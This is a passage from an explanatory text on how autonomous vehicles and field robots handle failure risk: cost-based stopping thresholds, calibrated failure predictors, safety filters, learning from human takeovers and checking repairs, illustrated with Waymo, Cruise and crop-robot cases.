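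The assumption that stopping prevents the failure matters more. If stopping prevents only a share *e* of failures, and every stop costs the same, the threshold rises to C_stop / (*e* × C_fail). With *e* at one half, the robot should stop only if the probability of failure is above 1/15, or about 0.07, and if stopping prevents no failures, it should never stop.

The consequences of stopping also vary from place to place. A taxi that stops on an empty side street inconveniences one passenger, but the same stop in front of a fire station could delay an ambulance. A single threshold for stopping across a whole city will therefore be wrong in many places. Elkan makes a similar point about credit cards, where a bank can sensibly refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate but approve a small one with the same risk of fraud.

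### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 3% of the moments to which the predictor assigns a 3% chance of failure end in failure. The scores in the previous section do not measure calibration. The area under the precision–recall curve depends only on how the predictor ranks the moments, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

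PAAD, the crop robot's failure predictor, probably overestimates the chance of failure. Only 7.7% of the moments in its training data were anomalous, so Ji and colleagues left out some normal moments and repeated some anomalous ones to balance the two. A network trained on data balanced this way predicts failure as if it were much more common than it is.

Elkan gives a correction for a changed base rate, the overall share of failures. It is easiest to write in odds, where the odds of *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the balanced data contain equal numbers of both kinds, the correction is:

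true odds = predicted odds × *b*/(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the real share of failures. As a simple illustration, suppose PAAD outputs one probability for each planned path and *b* is 0.077. An output of 0.5 then means a true probability of 7.7%, so a threshold of 0.5 is less risky than it looks. It would suit a failure that costs about 12 times as much as a needless stop. For a cost ratio of 30, the threshold on PAAD's output should be about 0.29. An engineer who applied 0.03 directly to the output would make the robot stop at a true risk of about 0.3%, which is far too cautious for that ratio.

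Experiments outside robotics support the concern. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for rebalancing data, describes work by Goorbergh et al. on logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Rebalancing made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. Moving the decision threshold improved the balance between catching rare cases and avoiding false alarms just as much as rebalancing did.

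Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how much rebalancing harms calibration on five public datasets, using two methods based on decision trees. Liu calculated calibration error by grouping similar predictions and averaging the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. Discarding common examples raised the error from 0.052 to 0.186, while repeating rare ones raised it only to 0.064. F1 rose slightly in both cases, so an engineer who looked only at F1 would have thought rebalancing helped.

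One fix is to *recalibrate* the predictor by fitting a curve that converts its outputs into the frequencies observed in data held back from training. In Liu's tests of SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class, recalibration cut the error from 0.061 to 0.021. The review cites other simulations in which it did not always work. PAAD is a neural network that processes images, so neither result applies to it directly, but its designers could run the same check on drives from a separate day.

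Checking whether predicted failure risks are accurate would take a lot of driving. Out of 1,000 independent moments with a 3% risk, about 30 should end in failure, and successive moments from one drive are far from independent. The base rate also differs between fields. Elkan's correction can adjust for this if the only change is that failures are more common, but weeds also change what the camera and laser record.

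### PAAD's streaming test

Ji and colleagues tested PAAD as a warning system on another 1.3 km of driving, 750 m in an ordinary corn field and 550 m among dense weeds. A camera-based system had steered the robot, and a person had reset it three times in the ordinary field and eight times in the weeds, so failures were between three and four times as frequent per metre there.

PAAD scored the robot's plan ten times a second by averaging the ten probabilities along the planned path, with less weight on distant points. It raised an alarm only after three scores in a row above 0.5, so that a single leaf passing a sensor would not trigger one. The researchers compared PAAD with two other networks and a simple laser rule that raised an alarm when objects within 0.3 m blocked 85% of the forward view.

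The last column below gives the total cost among the weeds, counting 1 for each false alarm and 30 for each missed failure.

| Method | Ordinary field: failures caught | Ordinary field: false alarms | Weeds: failures caught | Weeds: false alarms | Weeds: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser rule | 2 of 3 | 10 | 2 of 8 | over 40 | over 220 |
| Cui et al. (camera only) | 3 of 3 | 20 | 8 of 8 | over 40 | over 40 |
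| NMFNet (camera and laser) | 3 of 3 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 19 | 79 |
| PAAD | 3 of 3 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 | 38 |
| No alarms at all | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 240 |

In the weeds, the camera-only network caught one failure that PAAD missed, but it raised more than 32 extra false alarms. Those extra alarms are worth accepting only if missing a failure is more than 32 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If it is 30 times as bad, PAAD is slightly better. If it is 100 times as bad, the camera-only network might be better, but we can't tell without knowing how far above 40 its false alarm count went.

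At 0.6 m per second, the robot covers 550 m in about 15 minutes. If each needless stop lasts a minute, PAAD adds 8 minutes to that time and the camera-only network adds more than 40. In the ordinary field, PAAD caught every failure and raised only one false alarm, which would hardly slow the work.

Eight failures are too few to show that a predictor that catches all 8 is better than one that catches 7. If the failures are independent, a predictor that catches 7 of 8 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%, at 95% confidence. The difference in false alarms is more convincing.

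The scoring also delays the alarm. Even if PAAD predicted perfectly, giving 0 to every point before a collision and 1 to every point after it, the average would pass 0.5 only when the collision was at most about 0.8 m ahead, or 1.3 seconds away at normal speed. The robot is slow enough to stop in that distance, but it loses much of the warning that the longer path offered. Because the score is an average over points, it is not the probability that the path will end in failure, so the stopping rule does not apply to it directly.

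The largest gap in the evidence is that Ji and colleagues replayed recorded data, so no alarm changed what the robot did. The test therefore cannot show how many failures a stop would have prevented or what happens after a false alarm. In the recording, the robot drove past a hanging leaf and its view cleared. If it had stopped, the leaf would still have been over its camera, and its predictor might have kept sounding the alarm until someone came. Ji and colleagues suggest that a robot with both sensors blocked could move to get a better view, but they leave this to future work.

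### Overriding the policy only at the edge

A *safety filter* checks the policy's command at each step and overrides it only if it would take the machine out of its recoverable states, so most commands go through unchanged. A state is *recoverable* if the machine can avoid failure from then on by choosing allowed actions as events unfold, despite any disturbances within stated limits. When the filter overrides a command, it substitutes a backup action, such as full braking.

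A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with maximum braking *a*, can still stop if the gap is larger than *v*²/(2*a*). At 25 mph on a dry road, with braking of 7 m/s², that is about 9 m. If the filter checks ten times a second, the car travels 1.1 m between checks, so the filter has to brake once the gap shrinks to about 10 m. Until then, the filter doesn't change how the policy drives, so it adds no delay.

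The method needs a good model rather than a calibrated probability. If rain halves the available braking, the car needs 18 m to brake, and a filter built for dry roads will act far too late. The filter also relies on the same sensors as the policy unless engineers give it its own. When the Munich van's software lost track of a bus, a filter using the same list of objects would have treated the lane as empty and let the van accelerate.

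The definition of failure determines which states count as recoverable. If a TerraSentia is stopped in front of a fallen stem and can't get past it without help, it has failed, even though a filter that guards only against collisions has worked as intended. To prevent this failure, the filter would have to keep the robot in states from which it can continue as well as stop. Those states are hard to compute in a field, where leaves bend and wheels slip, which is one reason to use a learned predictor there instead.

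### Planning for the worst case and the freezing robot

Engineers can build caution into the plan itself. An ordinary planner chooses the path with the best expected outcome. A worst-case planner sets limits on what other people might do, finds the worst outcome each path could have within those limits, and picks the path whose worst outcome is least bad. This method doesn't require estimates of how likely each behaviour is, so it is useful when nobody has measured those likelihoods.

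A planner that allows for every possible pedestrian movement can leave a vehicle stuck in a crowd, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. Suppose a taxi needs to turn across a busy crosswalk, and its planner assumes that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 2 m per second. Three seconds from now, each pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle 12 m across, which is wide enough to cover three traffic lanes. With a few pedestrians nearby, the circles block every path, so the taxi waits, and if more people keep arriving, it never leaves. Better sensors do not solve the problem, because the uncertainty is about where people will go next.

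When a car edges forward into a crowd, some pedestrians wait and others walk round it, which leaves the car room to move. A planner can account for this by predicting people's movements separately for each path the car might take, instead of predicting them once and then looking for a gap. It can then allow a slow, early move that pedestrians can easily notice, while still ruling out a sudden one.

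This approach creates a different danger, because a planner that assumes people always give way will drive at someone who is looking at a phone. A sensible compromise is to rely on people's cooperation to make progress but not to avoid collisions. At 1.5 m/s, with half a second to react and gentle braking of 3 m/s², a car stops in just over a metre, so it can creep forward and stop if people don't make room. Creeping can still confuse people, as it did the driver who ran into Waymo's prototype in Mountain View.

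### Slowing down on flooded roads

A machine can also slow down instead of carrying on or stopping. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter and gives its software more time to interpret an unclear scene. Suppose again that a failure costs 30 and that a stop costs 1 and always prevents the failure, while slowing costs 0.2 and prevents 60% of failures. If *p* is the probability of failure when the machine carries on, the expected costs are 30*p* for carrying on, 0.2 + 12*p* for slowing and 1 for stopping. The machine should slow down when *p* passes about 1% and stop when it passes about 7%. Without the option to slow, it would have to stop at about 3%, so a low-cost intermediate response avoids many stops.

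Slowing down helps only if it reduces the danger, which is unlikely in deep water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. The recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles, addresses software that "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads, according to the NHTSA filing.

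The software had detected the water, so its first mistake was how it responded. SFist suspects that Waymo had overcorrected after earlier cars halted in traffic for small puddles. This is a guess, but such a mistake is easy to make. Engineers trying to reduce needless stops can raise the threshold for stopping at any water, when they should have separated shallow water from deep.

### Keeping the cars off the road

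As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

A narrower domain protects a car only if someone recognises the danger before the car reaches it. Later in May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. AJC (2026) describes a passenger whose taxi got stuck in water three times on one trip. The first time, the car's fallback of pulling over for safety led it into a flooded church car park. The third time, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water while traffic in the other lane kept moving. Waymo told the newspaper that weather service alerts were only one of its inputs.

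Stationary cars were the problem in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that heavy rain left at least five Waymo cars immobile in flooded streets. One of them blocked the lane with the least water, which other drivers needed, and staff took half an hour to move another to the right-hand lane remotely. Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road as the storm approached.

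Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) leaves open whether the cars were unable to drive through the water or their software prevented them from trying. These are different faults to an engineer, but either one would have held up the drivers behind. Stopping would have saved the car in San Antonio, but in San Francisco it was itself a failure because it blocked a street.

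Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the cars in the depot prevented them from driving into floods or blocking fire engines, but it also cancelled every trip that would have gone well, in the week of Thanksgiving. Narrowing the domain is a blunt form of caution that works best for dangers that can be forecast reliably.

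### Asking for help during a power cut

A machine that asks for help can use human judgement without giving up its task. However, it has to wait for an answer, and how long it waits depends on how many other machines are asking.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and that the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped before a junction with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of one and forced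 drivers to swerve around them.

The stopping rule treats each decision separately, but here the stops were connected. Suppose a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, each car gets a quick answer. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting in the road. Each stop does more harm when so many other cars have stopped, so a car that assumes the harm of a stop on a normal day will ask for help too readily.

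The power cut also made it harder for cars to call for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. A car therefore needs a fallback for when its call for help goes unanswered, such as crossing slowly when its turn comes or pulling over before the junction.

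Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment. After the power cut, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. To judge this trade-off, an outsider would need to know how often staff had told a car not to go, which Waymo's account does not include.

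### Moving after a collision

An autonomous vehicle that moves to avoid blocking traffic can cause a worse failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. It finally stopped after 8.8 seconds, because its software detected that the wheels were slipping. It never recognised that a person was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower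 legs throughout.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, describes software that, after a collision, either kept the car still or pulled it out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact was. In the collision that prompted the recall, the software classified the impact as a side impact. The car was right to stop at first, but it then dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to make it safe. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars blocking streets may have encouraged this design.

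The taxi had also been too confident before the crash, the opposite of the freezing robot's problem. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane, but traffic blocked her in the next one, where the other driver hit her. According to the investigation, the taxi could still have avoided any contact by braking immediately when she came back into its lane.

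A probability threshold is a poor way to decide whether to move after a collision. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so engineers would have almost no examples for calibrating a predictor. The risks are also extremely unequal, since moving may kill someone and waiting blocks a lane for a short time. Koopman instead recommends a fixed rule under which the car waits briefly for remote staff and does not move until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone who may be underneath. This rule would make cars hold up traffic after many harmless bumps, and a city that wants safe taxis would have to accept some of those delays.

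## Repairing the system with failure data

Engineers can repair a system with a fixed rule like Koopman's, which needs no training data and can be written in one sentence, but his rule only covers what happens after a collision. Many failures can't be fixed with such a simple rule, so engineers have to change how the machine drives, what it can sense or where it may go.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Main risk |
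|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain | Sometimes the same day | Every failure in the excluded places or weather, whatever its cause | The machine does less work, and the danger may appear elsewhere |
| Add a rule | Fast once engineers agree on the wording | Only the situations that the rule describes | The rule conflicts with another goal, such as keeping traffic moving |
| Edit the policy locally | Slower, because engineers have to train and test the change | Dangerous states from which the machine can still recover | The software misjudges which states are dangerous |
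| Retrain the policy | Slow, because it needs new data and broad testing | Potentially every situation, including ones nobody listed | The machine loses skills that it had |
| Change sensors or hardware | Usually slowest, because every machine needs new parts | Failures that software cannot prevent, such as a blocked view or poor grip | High cost, and old training data may not match the new sensors |

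Engineers often start with a fast repair and follow it with a slower one. For example, Waymo restricted its cars on the day floodwater swept one into a creek, before it had a software fix.

Waymo's recalls show roughly how a fleet operator learns from failures. The company reviews similar failures together, restricts the cars if it can, changes the software and updates the whole fleet. One car's failure can therefore change how about 4,000 cars drive. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo retrained a network, added a rule or did both, so engineers elsewhere can learn what failed but not how Waymo fixed it.

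The cause of a failure limits which repairs can work. Tommaselli and colleagues rebuilt their crop robot's planner because gaps in the row had confused the earlier system, CropFollow++. In a test row with an 8.7 m gap on one side, the new system crossed the gap without a collision in 14 of 15 runs, while CropFollow++ did so in one of 15. Over whole rows of 74.6 m, however, the new system barely reduced collisions, from an average of 5.3 per run to 5.1. In many of the remaining cases, uneven ground threw the robot off its heading. More pictures of gaps would not help with this problem, and the researchers suggest a controller that corrects for it.

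### Why copying good driving is not enough

In *imitation learning*, a network learns to choose the action that an expert took in each situation. Retraining a policy this way on more examples of good driving adds little data about recovering from errors, because experts seldom get into trouble. If a person drives a robot down the middle of a crop row, the recordings contain almost no images from 15 cm to the left. When a small steering error takes the robot there, its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it even further off course.

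Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. Then:

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

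The square comes from two factors. The chance of making an error somewhere in T steps is at most about Tε. After that error, the learner may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task, which can raise its total loss by as much as T.

Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
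2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the right action.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the policy, and repeat.

For a policy whose error rate is ε in the states that it reaches itself, the limit is:

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *u*Tε

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If each wrong action counts as one mistake and does no further harm, *u* is 1.

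With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case limit for plain imitation is 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes, so the learner could be wrong at every step. The worst-case limit for the second policy is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Ross and colleagues also give a formula for an example in which each prediction depends on the one before. For these values, it gives about 29 mistakes, which is still far more than one.

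The improvement depends on several assumptions. If a single wrong turn can get the robot stuck where even an expert cannot free it, *u* can be as large as T, and the limit goes back up to 100. The learner's states are also often harder than the expert's, so the error rate may be higher there. DAgger comes within a constant of the linear limit only after enough rounds of training. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly an error measure with a single lowest point, and deep neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition.

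DAgger worked well in a racing game, where Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart on a track floating in space. With plain imitation, more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all very similar. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no example of how to get away from one. It often ended up pressed against an obstacle, much like a crop robot against a stalk.

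DAgger is harder to use on a public road because a half-trained policy would have to drive the car into trouble to collect the examples, and a safety driver can't easily judge how far they would have turned a wheel they aren't holding. Engineers can stage small errors instead. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard experiment in which a person started the robot off-centre or at an angle and steered it back by remote control, so that the recordings would include corrections.

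### Learning from disengagements

Test drives already produce failure data, because a person takes over whenever the robot goes wrong. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), short for "learning to navigate from disengagements", trains a network on these takeovers, which it calls disengagements. The network receives a camera image and a sequence of possible steering actions, and predicts the probability of a disengagement at each step. LaND uses these predictions to choose where to drive. PAAD, the failure predictor for TerraSentia, learned from similar records but only raises an alarm.

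At each step, a planner compares thousands of possible action sequences and looks for the one with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ [*d*ₕ + α(*a*ₕ − *g*)²]

Here *d*ₕ is the predicted probability of a disengagement at step *h*, *a*ₕ is the change of heading, *g* is the heading that leads to the destination, and α sets how much the destination matters. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. It learns to stay on the sidewalk because a person intervenes when it leaves, so nobody has to program what a sidewalk is.

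Kahn and colleagues collected data from 17.4 km of sidewalk driving in six hours. A person with a remote control took over when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. There were 1,926 of these disengagements, about one every 9 m. The researchers then tested the system on 2.3 km of sidewalks that were not in the training data.

| Method | Average distance per disengagement |
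|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
| Imitation learning | 13.4 m |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 2.0 m |

The gap is large, but the imitation method learned mostly from imperfect robots. The training data came from robots running LaND and the two rival methods, and the researchers removed only the 2 m around each disengagement. The test shows that disengagements contain useful information that plain imitation doesn't use, but it doesn't show that LaND would beat a policy trained on a skilled person's driving.

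*BADGR*, an earlier system by Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), needs even less human help. The robot drives around semi-randomly, detects its own collisions and bumps with its lidar and motion sensors, and usually frees itself by backing up and turning. It learned from 42 hours of such driving. In an urban test, BADGR and a lidar-based system both reached the goal in all 25 runs, but BADGR's ride was about a third less bumpy because it had learned to prefer paved paths. Learning from collisions suits a 17 kg robot on a lawn, but not a taxi, which has to learn to avoid pedestrians without hitting any.

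### What an intervention leaves unclear

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that in DAgger, the expert judges whether the learner's action was right and, if not, what the learner should have done. An intervention provides this information only when the person chooses to step in, and often provides only part of it. Its timing shows that the person thought something was wrong. What the person does next may show the right action, as when a safety driver brakes and steers around a parked van. But when someone carries a TerraSentia back to the centre of the row, the robot gets no example of how to avoid the stalk. LaND learns from the timing and ignores how the person drove the robot back.

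The timing of a failure label can be misleading. Ji and colleagues recorded a failure once the crop robot could not continue, but the people supervising LaND also stepped in before failures, so the same label sometimes marks a near failure in LaND's data. A driver who reacts one second late at 25 mph intervenes 11 m after the mistake, and a network may wrongly associate the mistake with whatever the car was doing at that point. A driver who reacts early may interrupt a manoeuvre that would have ended well. In the Munich study, six of 30 disengagements were unnecessary.

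People also intervene for different reasons. *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021) describes supervisors who took over a walking robot when it came too close to people, was in danger itself, or left the sidewalk and did not return. A person may also take over because waiting is tedious. If all of these interventions get the same label, a network trained on them cannot learn to distinguish a serious danger from an inconvenience. The corrections vary too. In the kiwifruit orchard, the person did not always begin a turn at the same point, so similar images could have different steering labels.

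A stretch without interventions is ambiguous too, because the robot may have driven well or the supervisor may have been looking elsewhere. Engineers can resolve some of this ambiguity by having supervisors press a button after each takeover to record the reason. They can also simulate what would have happened without the takeover, and give the example less weight if the machine recovers.

### Adapting to a new crop or season

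A crop robot's surroundings change as the plants grow, a problem that a driverless taxi mostly avoids. A vision model trained on young corn in June may misread the same field in August. Labelling new images for every growth stage would take a lot of work, so *AdaCropFollow*, by Sivakumar and colleagues, adapts the model without human labels.

The original model learned from 6,733 labelled images of early-season corn. Like CropFollow++, it reduces each image to three points, the vanishing point and one for each crop line. In a new field, the robot runs this model on 1,000 images. The program keeps an image only if the model is confident about the vanishing point, that point is at a plausible height, and the crop lines are in plausible positions. The distance between the lines must also be within 25% of the value expected from the row spacing. The program then moves the predicted points to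 fit the known geometry exactly and trains the model on the corrected points. It repeats this process five times, and later rounds can include images that the first model misread.

Sivakumar and colleagues tested this in three late-season corn fields and an orchard. At all four sites, the error in the robot's estimated heading was about 0.03 radians, or less than two degrees. This was 34% to 82% lower than the error of the better of two older models without adaptation. In one corn field, the error in its sideways position was 0.080 of the row width, compared with 0.263 for CropFollow++. If the rows are 0.75 m apart, these errors are 6 cm and 20 cm, and TerraSentia has about 22 cm to spare on each side.

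Some of the improvement may come from the newer image encoder in AdaCropFollow, since the comparison did not include the same encoder without adaptation. In the orchard, a rival method that checks its predictions against a mirrored image estimated the sideways position better. The researchers used recorded images, so they have not yet shown that the robot crashes less.

Adaptation took 312 seconds on the kind of computer robots carry, which is short enough to run during a break at the edge of a field. The program needs a starting model that gets at least a few images right. If the new field looks so different that no prediction passes the checks, the program has nothing to learn from. It also assumes straight rows.

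### Repairing a policy without losing old skills

Retraining can damage abilities unrelated to the failure, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A network uses many of the same internal numbers for different situations, so changing them to fix one junction may change how the car drives through others. AdaCropFollow limits this forgetting by leaving the encoder unchanged and adapting only a small final part of the network. But its tests covered only the new fields, so they don't show whether an adapted robot can still follow young corn. A farmer could keep a copy of the old version to use the next spring.

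Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, go further and leave the entire original policy unchanged. Their method adds a correction that operates only in certain states. They divide the states the car might be in as follows:

- In the *feasible set*, the original policy will keep the car safe from then on.
- In the *recoverable set*, the original policy would eventually fail, but a different sequence of actions can still bring the car safely back to the feasible set.
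- In all other states, the car is already unsafe or cannot get back to the feasible set safely.

The edited policy is:

π_edited(*s*) = π(*s*) + *g*(*s*) · δ(*s*)

Here π(*s*) is the original policy's output in state *s*, δ(*s*) is a learned correction, and *g*(*s*) is a switch that is either 0 or 1. One network estimates whether the car is in the feasible set, and another estimates whether it can return. The switch turns on when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1. It turns off when the first rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the correction from rapidly switching on and off. Like a safety filter, the method intervenes only near danger, but it aims to return the car to states where the original policy can drive without correction.

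Guan and Li tested the method in simulation on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. The original policy hit something or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained the whole policy by reinforcement learning, using the same dangerous training scenarios. The last column gives the total of remaining and new failures.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios that stayed safe | Total unsafe scenarios |
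|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 of 1,464 | 244 |
| Retrained on failures | 111 of 244 | 871 of 1,464 | 726 |
| Edited | 117 of 244 | 1,451 of 1,464 | 140 |

Retraining repaired almost as many failures as editing but caused 593 new ones, leaving the car unsafe in about three times as many scenarios as before. An engineer who checked only the 244 original failures would have thought the two repairs nearly equal. Editing caused 13 new failures, so it reduced the number of unsafe scenarios by 43% overall, slightly less than the 48% Guan and Li report for the originally unsafe scenarios alone.

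The comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage because the retrained policy learned only from failures. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing in older data. In a test of BADGR in a new area, the robot crashed in every trial with its original model. After driving there for three more hours, it reached the goal every time with a model trained on both the old and new data, but still failed in most trials with one trained only on the new data. DAgger also keeps the examples from every earlier round.

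Guan and Li also prove that the edited car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. The proof assumes that the boundaries of these sets are known exactly, but neural networks estimate them from simulated drives of limited length. The 13 new failures show that the guarantee does not fully hold in practice.

One of Guan and Li's examples also shows how much the definition of failure matters. A car slows for a red light while another vehicle enters its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car brakes and the two collide. Under the edited policy, it speeds up in short bursts and clears the other vehicle by 53 cm. Guan and Li do not mention whether the light had changed, and their safety test covers only collisions and leaving the drivable area, so running a red light could count as a successful repair. The side vehicle also followed its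 recorded path regardless of what the car did, whereas a real driver might have sped up or braked.

### Overfitting and timidity

A repair can also work only for the cases engineers used to make it. Kahn and colleagues ran LaND on 1.3 km of new sidewalk, trained it further on the data from that run, and tested it on the same 1.3 km. The distance per disengagement rose from 101 m to 218 m, which corresponds to about 13 disengagements before the extra training and six after. With counts this small, chance could explain part of the difference. The robot may also have learned those particular hedges and driveways. Only a test on other sidewalks could show whether its driving had improved in general.

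Companies face the same problem when they train on reported failures. Suppose engineers retrain a taxi on many copies of the 8 May crash, in which crossing traffic hid a police officer. The taxi might learn to wait whenever a lorry crosses in front of it. It would then avoid the crash in every replay without having learned to remember an officer's signal. Training on the varied scenes that engineers use to diagnose the crash would help. Engineers can also look for whole categories of failure before they collect data, as Gupta and colleagues did for their office robot.

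Failure data can also make a machine too cautious. LaND filled half of each training batch with sequences that end in a disengagement, although the data contained only 1,926 disengagements among 34,800 recorded points. As with PAAD, such balancing tends to make a network overestimate risk. The overestimate probably did little harm on the sidewalk, because the planner chose only the steering and had no destination to weigh against the risk. Before giving the same robot the option to stop, engineers would need to correct the inflated probabilities, which could otherwise make it stop far too often.

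Excessive caution is also hard to unlearn. In BADGR's off-road test, the lidar-based system sometimes classed tall grass as an obstacle, turned a full circle looking for a path and gave up. BADGR had driven through grass during its random exploration, so it had learned that some of it was passable. A crop robot that stops at every hanging leaf never collects evidence that it can push past some of them, and retraining it on its own drives would only reinforce the habit. Its engineers can keep the recordings from before the repair, when the robot still pushed past leaves, and let it try again at low speed where a collision would do little damage.

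## Checking that a repair worked

A repaired machine can still fail in the old way, and the repair can also cause failures that the machine never had before. Guan and Li's retrained driving policy did both. Engineers can catch these problems by checking a repair in five steps:

1. *Replay the original failures* with the new software, and confirm that it no longer makes the first wrong decision.
2. *Vary them* in a simulator by changing the timing, the positions and the light, in case the repair only suits the recorded scenes.
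3. *Test for new faults* by running scenes that the old version handled well. Software engineers call this *regression testing*, because a *regression* is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work.
4. *Release the update in stages*, starting with a few machines.
5. *Count recurrences against exposure*, meaning the number of chances the machine had to fail, such as the stopped school buses it met.

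Passing the early steps doesn't guarantee success in the field. Tommaselli and colleagues' redesigned crop robot did well in its gap test but was hardly better than the original over whole rows.

A staged release lets engineers compare updated cars with cars that haven't been updated, on the same streets in the same week. But when failures are rare, each stage has to last a long time. Suppose a fleet illegally passes two school buses each week, and engineers update half the cars. If the repair does nothing, each half should have about one violation in the following week. The updated half would have a 37% chance of having none, so an engineer who saw a week without violations could easily approve a useless repair.

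### Searching for what an update broke

In regression testing, engineers have to guess which abilities an update might have damaged. Lee and colleagues developed *differential adaptive stress testing*, a search that needs less guessing. It runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the new system and one with the old, and the learning program searches for cases where only the new system fails.

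The program tries to maximise this total:

total reward = *F*(new) − *F*(old) + Σ [log *p*(new) + log *p*(old)]

*F* and the logarithms work as in ordinary adaptive stress testing, so *F* is highest when a system fails. If both systems fail, the two rewards cancel. Finding failures of the new system and then replaying them on the old one would be simpler, but that search could spend most of its time on failures that both systems share.

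Both simulators use the same random numbers, so the two systems face the same disturbances until one of them reacts differently. After that, the disturbances can differ too, so a failure found this way doesn't always mean the old system would have survived the same events.

Lee and colleagues used a search to compare a prototype of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. They then repeated the search with the two systems' roles reversed.

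| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situations searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Near collisions found | 28 | 39 |
| Starting situations that led to them | 10 | 22 |

The search kept the ten best paths from each starting situation, so several near collisions can be versions of the same one. The comparison of 10 with 22 is therefore fairer than that of 28 with 39. Both comparisons agree in direction with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

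ACAS X was safer than TCAS overall but did worse in some situations. It waits longer before alerting pilots, and in one large set of simulated encounters it alerted about half as many aircraft as TCAS. In one of the near collisions, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and it could not level off in time after the alert. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both aircraft earlier. Lee and colleagues judged all the cases they found to be rare in real flying, so a designer might reasonably accept them in exchange for fewer unnecessary alerts.

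### The school bus repair

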